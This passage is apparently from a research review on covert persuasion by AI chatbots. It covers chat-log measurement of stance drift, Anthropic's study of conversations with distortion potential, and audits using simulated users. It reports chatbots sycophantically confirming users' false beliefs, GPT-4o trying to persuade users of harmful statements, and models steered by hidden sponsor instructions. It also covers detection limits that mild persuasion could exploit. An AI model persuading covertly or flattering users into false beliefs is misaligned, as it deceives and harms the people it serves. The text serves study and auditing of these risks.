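Neither argument applies much to covert persuasion by a chatbot that people already use. Tadepalli says that he is concerned with political and social media persuasion, and that an AI that controls a platform could manipulate its recommendations instead. Someone who ignores a stranger's text message may still ask their usual chatbot what a ballot measure would do.

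### Influence operations and who finds them

Covert influence operations use fake accounts to spread messages for a government or other sponsor while hiding who is behind them. Readers usually don't recognize the source, and often don't recognize the aim either. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

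These operations clearly failed to attract an audience, but the Breakout Scale measures spread, not changes of mind. An account that held long private conversations with 500 people and changed the views of 50 would score low because its messages would not spread. The first report is also more than two years old and shows little about what current models can do in conversation. Hackenburg and his co-authors cite reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public.

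In Tadepalli's other example, an American one, the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against export controls and for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, and says he sees many bots on social media but no sign that they persuade people.

According to Tadepalli, none of the discoveries of these accounts began with a reader realising that an AI had tried to persuade her. OpenAI could see what the operators were typing into ChatGPT, and the Midas Project searched for them. Similarly, in the Reddit experiment, Reddit's systems caught many of the accounts and the researchers revealed the rest.

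The known cases of covert AI persuasion are a biased sample. Investigators notice accounts that post in bulk, repeat the same phrases or reply to each other, which are habits of a clumsy operation. Operators who run models on their own computers never appear in OpenAI's records. Likewise, the bots that people recognise on social media are the ones that failed to pass as human. It is circular to conclude from these examples that bots don't persuade, because they exclude any account that persuaded people without being noticed.

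If successful covert persuasion leaves no visible cases, a lack of cases is not evidence that it is either rare or widespread. Kalla's experiment avoids this problem because its comparison would have picked up a shift even if every participant missed it. It is therefore better evidence for small effects than the midterms and the influence operations combined.

### Small shifts across many users

An effect of one percentage point, though tiny for an individual, can add up across a population. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users covertly argued for one side of a question on which they were evenly split. Of the 500 million who disagreed with that side, if 1% switched, as in Kalla's experiment, that would be 5 million people.

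The total from this multiplication is hard to trust because the true effect in Kalla's experiment could be zero, which would make the total zero as well. The calculation also assumes that an economic policy is typical of what an operator would want to promote, and that users hear nothing from rivals. A larger scale also makes discovery more likely, since curious users, outside testers and the company's own staff could all detect an instruction that reaches a billion people.

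Eight weeks is short compared with the years that people may spend with a chatbot, and small shifts might add up over that time. If persuasion lost 60% of its effect every month, eight weeks of steady exposure would already produce more than four fifths of the largest possible shift, and a year would add little more. But the later follow-up found 14% of the AI's effect remaining after a median of ten months, far more than would remain at that rate. Some of the persuasion apparently lasts, and the lasting part could build up slowly. Testing this would require an experiment of a year or more.

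A widely used model also gives everyone the same slant. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) observes that one model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights, and that this can affect people who think the tool is neutral. Much of the influence of biased human advisers cancels out because they disagree with one another, but the bias of a single popular chatbot does not, even if nobody intended it. 虎嗅网 argues that as AI becomes the main way into search, shopping and political news, a small gain in persuasion per conversation could give a platform great power. It also notes that people have had similar fears about every new medium and have often overestimated the effects.

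Changing the result of a close contest could require contacting far fewer than 5 million people. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. At the generous rate of 170 votes per 100,000 targeted voters, a texting campaign would need to contact about 316,000 people to gain that many. A campaign could afford that, but so could its opponent, and nobody knows beforehand which state will be so close. A chatbot provider that favoured one candidate would have an advantage over campaigns, because both parties' supporters would already be using its product and neither party could buy the same access.

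Kalla's result is least reassuring for commercial choices. The obstacles that protect voters are mostly missing when someone asks a chatbot which book to buy. She started the conversation, so the chatbot already has her attention. No rival seller responds, and she chooses within minutes, before any influence can fade. The shoppers whom Salvi and colleagues studied were in that position, and many took a sponsored book even when the chatbot hid its intent. They were also in an experiment, but asking a chatbot for a recommendation is ordinary, whereas economic policy has to come up by chance.

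## What conversation logs can show about changing views

Chatbot companies hold records of millions of conversations that took place outside experiments. If people's views change as they use a chatbot, some of those changes should appear in what they type. Researchers could look for stance drift, a change in the position a user expresses within one conversation or across many, and check whether users drift towards the side the chatbot favours.

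### Measuring stance drift

Researchers find conversations on a contested question in which the user states a position at least twice. A classifier, usually a language model with written instructions, rates the user's earliest and latest positions. It separately labels which side, if any, the chatbot's replies favoured. The researchers compare how far users' positions shifted when the chatbot favoured one side, favoured the other or gave balanced answers.

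Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her city council about a proposed charge for driving into the centre. At first she calls it a tax on people who can't afford to live near their work. The chatbot drafts the letter but mentions that most low-paid commuters in the city take the bus, and that the charge would pay for more buses. She asks how many more. After reading the answer, she writes that the charge might be fair if the extra buses come first, and asks for a new draft that says so.

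A classifier might rate her first message −2 and her last +1 on a scale from −2 (firmly against the charge) to +2 (firmly for it). It rates the chatbot's replies as favouring the charge, so she has moved three points in the chatbot's direction. The classifier should rate her messages without access to their order or the chatbot's replies. Otherwise it may count her as persuaded just because the chatbot's argument was good.

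A change in one person's opinion proves little without a comparison group. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) examined the chat logs of 83 people for changes of opinion. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. A researcher who saw only the first group's logs would have attributed about twice as many changes to the chatbot as it probably caused. In ordinary logs, this comparison is valid only if users who got one-sided answers and users who got balanced ones were alike to begin with.

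People who start out agreeing with the chatbot need to be counted separately. Akbulut and colleagues call their change "belief strengthening" and measure it only among people who begin neutral or in agreement. This group is especially important in logs because ordinary chatbots often agree with their users, and counting only reversals would miss people whose views had hardened.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes a finer method. GPT-4.1 reads each pair of consecutive messages from a user, along with the chatbot's reply between them, and labels whether the user moved towards agreeing with a motion, moved away from it or didn't move. It labels the chatbot's messages in the same way. But the study's participants also wrote down their opinions before and after the conversation, which ordinary users don't do.

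### Few users state a view

Most conversations can't show a shift in the user's views because the user never takes a position. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined political conversations in three collections. Users stated a view in only 8.2% of those from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and 10.6% of those from LMSYS-Chat, a similar collection. The figure was 27.8% in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users chose to share publicly. A study that relied on shared chats would therefore describe users who state their views unusually often.

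Political conversations are uncommon. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier found 1,493 among 42,300 American conversations in WildChat, or 3.5%. Of those, 1,019 had at most three turns, which leaves little room for a view to change. If users stated a view in 8.2% of the other 474, about 39 usable conversations would remain, or roughly one in a thousand of the American conversations. The number could be higher, since people may reveal more in longer chats, or lower, since a user has to state a view twice to show a change.

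A company with 100 million conversations a day would still have tens of thousands of usable ones daily, but researchers who depend on public collections would have too few to study most questions.

### When words and views differ

The woman with the letter may not have changed her mind. She may have decided the council would take a moderate letter more seriously. Writing and document processing account for 34.4% of the political turns in WildChat, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*. A student who opposes the death penalty may still ask for an essay in favour of it.

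Politeness causes a similar problem. In the field experiment *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. A sizable minority of the users reflected on their behaviour, and some said they were willing to change. Yet the researchers found no difference in later behaviour between users who had talked to a chatbot and a control group. Users who had reflective conversations also did not change noticeably more than those who had hostile ones. A classifier that read only the chats would have counted the reflective conversations as successes.

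Conversation logs can also miss real changes in view, because people can change their minds without writing anything that reveals it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants rated a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements about as likeable and convincing as a control chatbot. If people can't tell such chatbots apart when asked, they are unlikely to mention a difference unprompted in their messages.

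Researchers can test a classifier on conversations where they have a separate record of what people thought. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives language models a Reddit post and a reply, asks whether the reply changed the poster's view, and compares the answers with the deltas that posters awarded. It scores agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Only 2.7% of human comments earned a delta in the Zurich researchers' data, so on similar data a classifier that always answered "no change" would be right 97% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

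Deltas don't record changes that a poster didn't notice or announce. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a better check. It pairs the transcripts of 488 people who talked to a chatbot that had a hidden objective with their belief ratings from before and after the conversation. It also sorts their replies into 16 strategies, from going along with the chatbot to confronting it about its intent. Researchers can use data like these to measure how often beliefs changed among people who sounded persuaded and among people who argued back. Such checks are uncommon, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* points out that most benchmarks for detecting manipulation are not tied to how real people behaved.

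### Working out who moved whom

When a user and a chatbot disagree at first and agree by the end, the chatbot may be the one that changed its position. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) measures such changes by having GPT-4o label a model's stance after each of 15 turns as critical, supportive, balanced or unclear, and then counting how often the label changes. A study of users' views needs to track the chatbot's stance in the same way. If the chatbot argued for the driving charge only after the woman had softened, its argument can't have caused her to soften.

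Checking the order of events doesn't completely solve the problem, because people choose what to ask. A woman who asks for the best arguments for the charge may already doubt her opposition to it. If the chatbot supplies them and she ends up in favour, the log looks the same as if it had persuaded a firm opponent. Comparing her with people who got balanced answers doesn't help, because they asked different questions.

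A user's views may also change after the conversation ends. The user may dismiss an argument but repeat it to a friend days later, or accept it and forget it within a month. To detect these changes, researchers would have to follow the same account over time, but few have the data to do so. Even *BeliefShift* (2026), which tests how models' opinions drift over a series of conversations, relies partly on invented dialogues and recommends using long-term records of real users instead.

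### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In the largest study of ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues avoided many of these problems by looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, without trying to measure whether the user's views had changed. They called this risk of distortion "disempowerment potential". Their sample was 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

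To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, a system in which language models read the conversations and people see only summaries of grouped conversations. A small model first removed conversations where distortion was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion and then described the relevant behaviour. Clio grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group.

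A conversation has potential for reality distortion when the chatbot could give the user false beliefs. In Anthropic's example, a user with ordinary symptoms fears a rare disease, and Claude confirms the diagnosis without caveats. Value judgement distortion concerns moral verdicts, as when Claude calls someone's partner "toxic" and the user accepts this. Action distortion concerns decisions that users hand over to the chatbot, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

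| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that distortion happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The researchers looked for signs of actual distortion in both moderate and severe cases, so the last row has more signs of it than there are severe cases.

Between 8% and 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with 5–6% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. Since software accounts for around 40% of conversations, it pulls the overall rate down.

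In most cases of reality distortion, Claude was agreeing with users rather than steering them towards a view of its own. For example, when users described being followed and asked whether they were crazy, Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Anthropic stresses that these users were seeking such answers and were "not being passively manipulated". In this report's terms, the danger is that users don't notice the effect, even though there is no hidden aim behind it. A chatbot that politely steered shoppers towards sponsored novels would probably get low ratings on all three scales, so the study doesn't show how common that kind of steering is.

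*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) also used real conversations to study delusional beliefs. Such beliefs are easier to find in a log than a small shift in a user's view on housing policy, because the user keeps returning to them and adding to them.

#### Potential and actual distortion

The severe cases show only that distortion could have happened. A person who asks Claude to write a difficult message may send it, rewrite it or delete it, and the conversation usually ends without showing which. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't check whether the same person came back a week later with a firmer belief or with regrets.

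Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion only when users mentioned it in the same conversation. Some users wrote that they had sent a message Claude wrote for them and "regretted it instantly". Others thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy, and most of them still believed in it. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound, since many people will act on bad advice without reporting back. That is reasonable if the classifier raised few false alarms, but they had only a handful of real examples to test it on.

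### Why rare events produce false alarms

False alarms matter more when the behavior a classifier is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a chatbot distorts the user's view in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 95% of these cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the other conversations (its specificity). The table shows the classifier's results for 100,000 conversations.

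| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| View distorted | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| View not distorted | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. Counting every alarm as correct would give a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

A researcher who knew the specificity exactly could subtract the expected false alarms, but a tiny error in the specificity would make the estimate much too high or too low. If the specificity were really 98.95%, about 1,049 of the 1,094 alarms would be false, and the estimate would fall from 100 distorted conversations to fewer than 50. To measure specificity that precisely, people would have to check about 150,000 undistorted conversations by hand.

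Reading a random sample of the alarms takes much less work. In a sample of 300, the researcher would find about 26 real cases and could estimate that between 5% and 12% of all the alarms were correct. But someone would have to read 300 private conversations, many about breakups or illness, which Clio is designed to prevent.

False alarms also make changes in the number of distorted conversations harder to notice. If a new model doubled that number from 100 to 200, alarms would rise by only 9%, from 1,094 to 1,188. A company that tracked alarms could easily mistake a doubling of the harm for ordinary variation.

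Sharma and colleagues' first stage limits false alarms, because the larger model could raise them only in the 110,233 conversations that remained. Even so, if the model wrongly rated 1% of those as severe for reality distortion, it would produce about 1,100 false cases. That could account for nearly all of the roughly 1,140 cases that the published rate corresponds to.

Nobody knows whether the error rate was that high. The researchers compared the model's ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones. The two ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Even perfect agreement on 50 conversations would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The summaries describe recognisable and disturbing patterns, so some of the severe cases are surely real, but the estimate of one in 1,300 is much less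 certain than the sample size suggests.

### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than that, which adds to the risk of training models on user approval.

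Timing may explain part of the gap between the thumbs-up rate for risky conversations and the baseline. The overall thumbs-up rate averaged about 77% in the first seven months and 83% after that, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. If they became twice as common between the two periods, timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate about one percentage point above the baseline. The researchers checked that the pattern held across topics, but they pooled the data from all the months.

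The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked Claude's help with a cover letter and ignored its verdict on their boss. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs also gave more thumbs-up than average, which fits the earlier argument that a persuaded person has no reason to complain. Ratings fell below the baseline where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements. That result is partly circular, because the classifier counted regret as a sign, and people who write that they regret following Claude's advice are likely to press thumbs-down. The value judgement result is especially doubtful because the researchers had found no real examples to test that classifier on.

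### The rise during 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the share kept rising for several months instead of jumping at the release.

People began to discuss more personal matters with Claude, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may also have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling, in which case the classifier would flag more conversations even if Claude behaved exactly as before.

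The increase could also come from Claude getting better at other things. Suppose that of every 1,000 rated conversations, 50 are risky and 500 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model halves the complaints, 750 rated conversations remain, and the risky share rises from 5% to 6.7% even though the number of risky conversations is the same. This could also happen within a topic, such as health, if fewer people complained about wrong answers.

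People who rate conversations differ from other users. The share of rated conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief rose to about 1% in August 2025, about twenty times the rate in ordinary conversations in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

### Model updates as natural experiments

A sudden change in views is easier to explain than a gradual one. When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, it usually picks the date for its own reasons and switches many users at once. The people who use the chatbot the day after the switch are much like those who used it the day before, but they are talking to a different model. The update is therefore a natural experiment, an event that separates otherwise similar groups without a researcher assigning them.

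Slow influences, such as growing trust in chatbots or an approaching election, should continue smoothly through the date of the switch to the new model. If users' stance drift changes abruptly on that date, the new model is the most likely cause. The change may be a jump in the level or a bend in the trend, which statisticians call a kink. For example, if a measure had been falling by 0.1 points a month and began falling by 0.3 on the day of the switch, the kink would be 0.2 points a month.

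Comparing conversations from before and after a model update can still mislead researchers. News of a release attracts new users, and a model that is better at essays attracts people with essays to write. Researchers may mistake these changes in users or tasks for changes in people's views. Each service also has only a few updates to study, however many conversations it records.

### The lock-in hypothesis

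In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used model updates to look for a feedback loop in which models learn from what people write and prefer, people learn from models, and later models learn from those people. The researchers suspect the loop could entrench popular beliefs, including false ones, and reduce the variety of ideas.

Their theory depends on people counting the same evidence twice. A user tells a chatbot what she thinks, the chatbot learns from her and many others, and she later treats its answer as independent support for her opinion. Qiu and colleagues model *N* − 1 users and one AI. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. Beliefs settle on a false answer with growing confidence when

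(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. Below the threshold, the group eventually reaches the truth. The model leaves out people who check facts or talk to each other. The researchers also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition does not necessarily hold for a chatbot with millions of users.

To look for early signs of the loop, they used WildChat, a dataset of a year of conversations by 167,062 people on a website that gave access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy from broad themes to specific ideas. Their main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

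Their measure of diversity takes random pairs of ideas from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. Two ideas about school prayer might share a small branch, while school prayer and tax policy might have only the whole tree in common. The score runs from 0, when all the ideas are identical, to 1, when all are unrelated. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair always held 100 concepts.

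On this measure, diversity fell over the year among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5's, which is mixed evidence for a loss of variety. The results around model updates were more consistent. The trend in diversity bent downwards at all three updates that the researchers could test. The website usually switched models some time after OpenAI had released them, so publicity about the release is less likely to have caused the bend.

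The evidence was weaker when Qiu and colleagues followed individuals. Among the most active 1% of users, they estimated the effect of updates on each person's diversity, allowing for time, language and other factors. All six versions of the analysis gave an estimated loss, but only two were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The agreement among the six is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the measures all use the same people's messages.

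Lower diversity doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's beliefs changed. If a model became better at school essays, more students might bring it the same few assignments, and the variety of ideas would fall even if nobody's opinions changed. Users also paste in text that a chatbot wrote, so some of the ideas attributed to users in the logs may have come from the model. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

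A better test would directly measure stance drift around an update that changed how a chatbot treats users' opinions, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. That version lasted less than a week, so any effect on users should have started and stopped within days, and few other causes would have the same timing. WildChat can't be used for this test because it covers only earlier models, but OpenAI could check whether users became firmer in opinions that ChatGPT had praised. It would have to follow the same accounts into May to see whether those opinions stayed firm after the praise stopped.

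## Audits with simulated users

A chat log shows what a chatbot told one person, but not what it would have told someone else who asked the same question. The log also usually belongs to the company that runs the chatbot. Outside researchers can get around both problems by simulating several users who differ in one respect, having them ask the same questions, and comparing the answers.

### From housing tests to fake accounts

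The method comes from tests for racial discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to audits of landlords that US government economists developed in the 1970s. In a common later version, researchers send employers equally good résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. A single employer could ignore Lakisha for many reasons, but if researchers assign the names at random and résumés with names like Lakisha get fewer replies across hundreds of employers, the name is the cause.

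Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing online platforms in a similar way. Their opening example is SABRE, American Airlines' computer reservation system, which listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive. Travel agents and competitors noticed, and the airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to favour its own flights.

In a sock-puppet audit, computer programs pose as users. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues opened 21 TikTok accounts a week for 27 weeks. Each week, nine accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring Democrats, nine watched up to 400 favouring Republicans, and three skipped this step. For the next six days, the accounts watched whatever TikTok recommended. Three language models labelled the politics of each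 video that had a transcript, and the researchers used the majority label.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, published in *Nature* in 2026, found that simulated Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Differences in likes, views and followers did not explain the gap. The study doesn't show that TikTok intended the skew, and it can't show an effect on voters because the accounts had no opinions to change.

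Researchers also have to check that the platform has recognised the persona. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched many partisan videos, but TikTok's recommendations barely reflected their supposed politics. Without that check, the researchers could have concluded that TikTok treated the accounts equally despite their different politics, when the personas had failed.

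### Auditing a chatbot step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether a shopping chatbot pushes more expensive phones on older customers. They write two personas, aged 28 and 68, who have the same budget and both want a good camera. Each persona asks for advice, objects to the price of the first suggestion, and then asks which phone to buy.

The researchers must decide how closely to script the conversation. Fixed lines keep the two customers identical except for age, but sometimes won't fit what the chatbot has just said. A second language model could improvise the customers' lines, which would sound more natural, but the customers might then differ in more than age.

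Auditors repeat each conversation many times because chatbots give varying answers even to identical questions. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, found that ChatGPT's answers to two identical requests had on average only 18% of their recommended products in common, although the researchers counted the same phone under two names as two products. Comparing one conversation per persona would therefore nearly always show a difference, even if the chatbot treated the personas alike.

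Finally, people or a language model classify the replies without knowing which persona received them. They record which phone the chatbot favoured and which techniques it used, such as false urgency or faint praise for a cheaper phone.

Detecting small differences takes many conversations. If the chatbot recommended the expensive phone to 20% of younger customers and 25% of older ones, researchers would need about 1,100 conversations per persona for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 20% and 22%, they would need about 6,500.

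Comparing a chatbot's answers to different simulated users can't reveal a bias that affects all of them equally. If the chatbot pushes the same sponsored phone on everyone, researchers need an outside standard, such as independent reviews or a price list, to detect the bias.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in everyday advice. They turned 40 Reddit posts on mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge into one-sentence questions. A language model simulated the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, and five models served as the chatbot. The researchers ran every combination of question, style and chatbot twice, once telling the chatbot simply to reply and once telling it to persuade, producing 6,000 conversations. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled up to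 three techniques in each reply from a list of 40.

With the plain instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies (99.96%) contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

The first number reflects the definition of persuasion more than the behaviour of chatbots. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of replies. One example in the labelling instructions is an explanation that nicotine patches reduce cravings by supplying a lower, controlled dose. If giving a reason like that counts as persuasion, so does nearly all advice. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. Their labels also record which techniques a reply uses but not what it argues for, so a reply that fairly sets out both sides of a question could score the same as one that pushes the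 user towards an answer.

The overall measure was already almost 100%, so it had little room to rise when the model was told to persuade, but the mix of techniques changed. "Framing" rose by 18 percentage points to over half of replies, while prompts for users to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. An auditor looking for a hidden instruction to persuade would learn more from the mix of techniques than from the overall measure.

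The comparison with humans is also uncertain. Two people annotated 53 AI replies and discussed their disagreements. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.847 with all labels pooled but 0.597 with each technique weighted equally, probably because rare techniques were harder to agree on. For 65 Reddit comments, the figures were 0.912 and 0.906. The AI annotator's accuracy score was 98.1 on AI replies but 73.3 on Reddit comments, so it may have missed techniques in the human writing. Its precision score on AI replies was 58.3, which suggests that neither person had marked about four in ten of the techniques it found there.

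### Persuasion on request

An operator with a hidden aim needs a model that will follow instructions to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would do this, using 600 statements that ranged from harmless facts to calls for mass murder. The researchers told each model to persuade a user of the statement. GPT-4o played the user, who began by disagreeing, and also judged whether each of the model's replies was an attempt at persuasion. The researchers counted attempts whether or not the simulated user was persuaded.

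Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried on 59 of the 100 statements promoting serious harm, although it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried on around 30%, while some other models nearly always refused. Newer models have replaced these, so the rates are out of date. But GPT-4o's behaviour shows that developers can't assume a model will refuse to promote something just because it refuses to help with it.

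GPT-4o's judgements of whether a model was attempting to persuade matched the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. The researchers' agreement with one another was 0.57 on a similar measure. GPT-4o was much worse at judging how strong an attempt was. When Kowal and colleagues had models persuade at one of 100 levels of intensity, GPT-4o identified the right level only 2% of the time. This is a problem for audits of covert persuasion because an operator who wants to go unnoticed will probably ask for mild persuasion.

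### Voting advice

Some audits have tested the chatbots that people already use. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok with 1,500 fictitious voter profiles, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It compared their answers with those of two established online voting tools. The authority's *AP warns* (2025) reports that either the hard-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA ranked first in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot.

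The 56% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the invented voters should have matched those parties. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a more telling result, which is that the chatbots hardly ever suggested some parties, even to voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly. This could affect votes even if nobody planned it.

Researchers in Denmark used a candidate test from the country's 2022 election to check chatbots for political bias. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

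A chatbot's refusals can limit what an audit with simulated users finds. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Gemini answered only 2% of prompts about elections. ChatGPT answered most of them but made mistakes, such as saying that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

### Product advice and hidden sponsors

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took 117 product questions from public collections of real chats. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the AI summaries in Google's search results) each question three times, using Dutch internet connections and no user accounts.

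| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a first-person preference, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers that call a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Products in common between two identical requests | 18% | 29% | 42% |

ChatGPT's "my pick" sounds like a friend's advice, but a friend would probably be more consistent if asked to recommend a phone again an hour later. The audit doesn't show whether money influenced any of the picks.

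Companies say they keep advertising separate from answers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may place ads below its responses for some users, Google can place them above, below or within AI Overviews, and Anthropic promises no ads in Claude. An auditor could check whether the answers stay neutral by asking the same questions every week and seeing whether a brand's share of recommendations jumps after the brand starts advertising. These questions could also reveal the effect of a model update, which outsiders may not otherwise know about. ChatGPT, for instance, didn't show Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues which model was answering.

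Auditors could also change the format of the question. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which operators nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. Most models recommended it. When users asked for a table, such recommendations became 47 times rarer across ten open models and disappeared in two from OpenAI. If a live chatbot recommends a flight that looks poor in its own table, an auditor has good reason to look for a sponsor.

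### What the chatbot remembers

Many chatbots keep notes about a user from earlier conversations, so two people can get different answers to the same question. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how a single note affected six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterms using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for each question. Three each came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar ran 3,000 trials, matching each answer written with a note to one written without.

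A note that the user liked a publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that the user was a Republican moved citations to the right, by about one source swapped in every five answers. A note that the user was a Democrat had no clear effect, perhaps because the models already leaned left without a note. The models did not seem to infer a user's politics from an occupation. Hagar also used a placebo note, which said that the user kept a houseplant, and it had no detectable effect.

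Another note described a user who distrusted mainstream media. It raised citations of the misleading articles by 6.3 percentage points on average, but most of that increase came from one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which went from 24% to 54%. OpenAI's models never cited them. The note also said the user was "developing a theory" about problems with the election's integrity, so a model might have cited a misleading article because it was relevant to that theory, or to rebut it.

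A user with such a note sees only her own answer and can't tell that her neighbour would get different sources, but an auditor can compare the two answers.

### The app and the developer interface

Hagar controlled the memory by building the surrounding software himself. Commercial apps rarely allow such control, so many researchers send their questions through the developer interface (API), which companies provide for building other products. The API is faster and lets researchers choose the model, but it leaves out parts of the app.

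Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the app and then, a fraction of a second later, to the API. On average, only 12.0% of the websites that ChatGPT cited in either answer appeared in both. For Gemini, it was 14.8%. These figures exaggerate the difference between the app and the API, because two identical requests to the same app shared only 26.0% of websites for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. Still, switching to the API roughly halved the overlap. The researchers had to guess which model ChatGPT's app was using, so the difference may come partly from using a different model.

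*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends that anyone auditing a copy of a chatbot at least run a small manual test on the real one to see whether the two behave alike. A test of a few dozen conversations would catch large differences but could easily miss a subtle push towards a sponsor.

Hagar tested memory outside a real app, and the product audit used real apps but left memory out. Researchers could test memory in real apps with the design Sandvig and colleagues preferred, which was to pay many people to use a platform and send in the results. Participants could use their own chatbot accounts, including whatever the chatbot had stored about them. The comparison would be less clean, since real people differ in far more than one trait, but researchers could partly correct for this by asking each person to repeat the question with memory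 switched off.

### Getting caught

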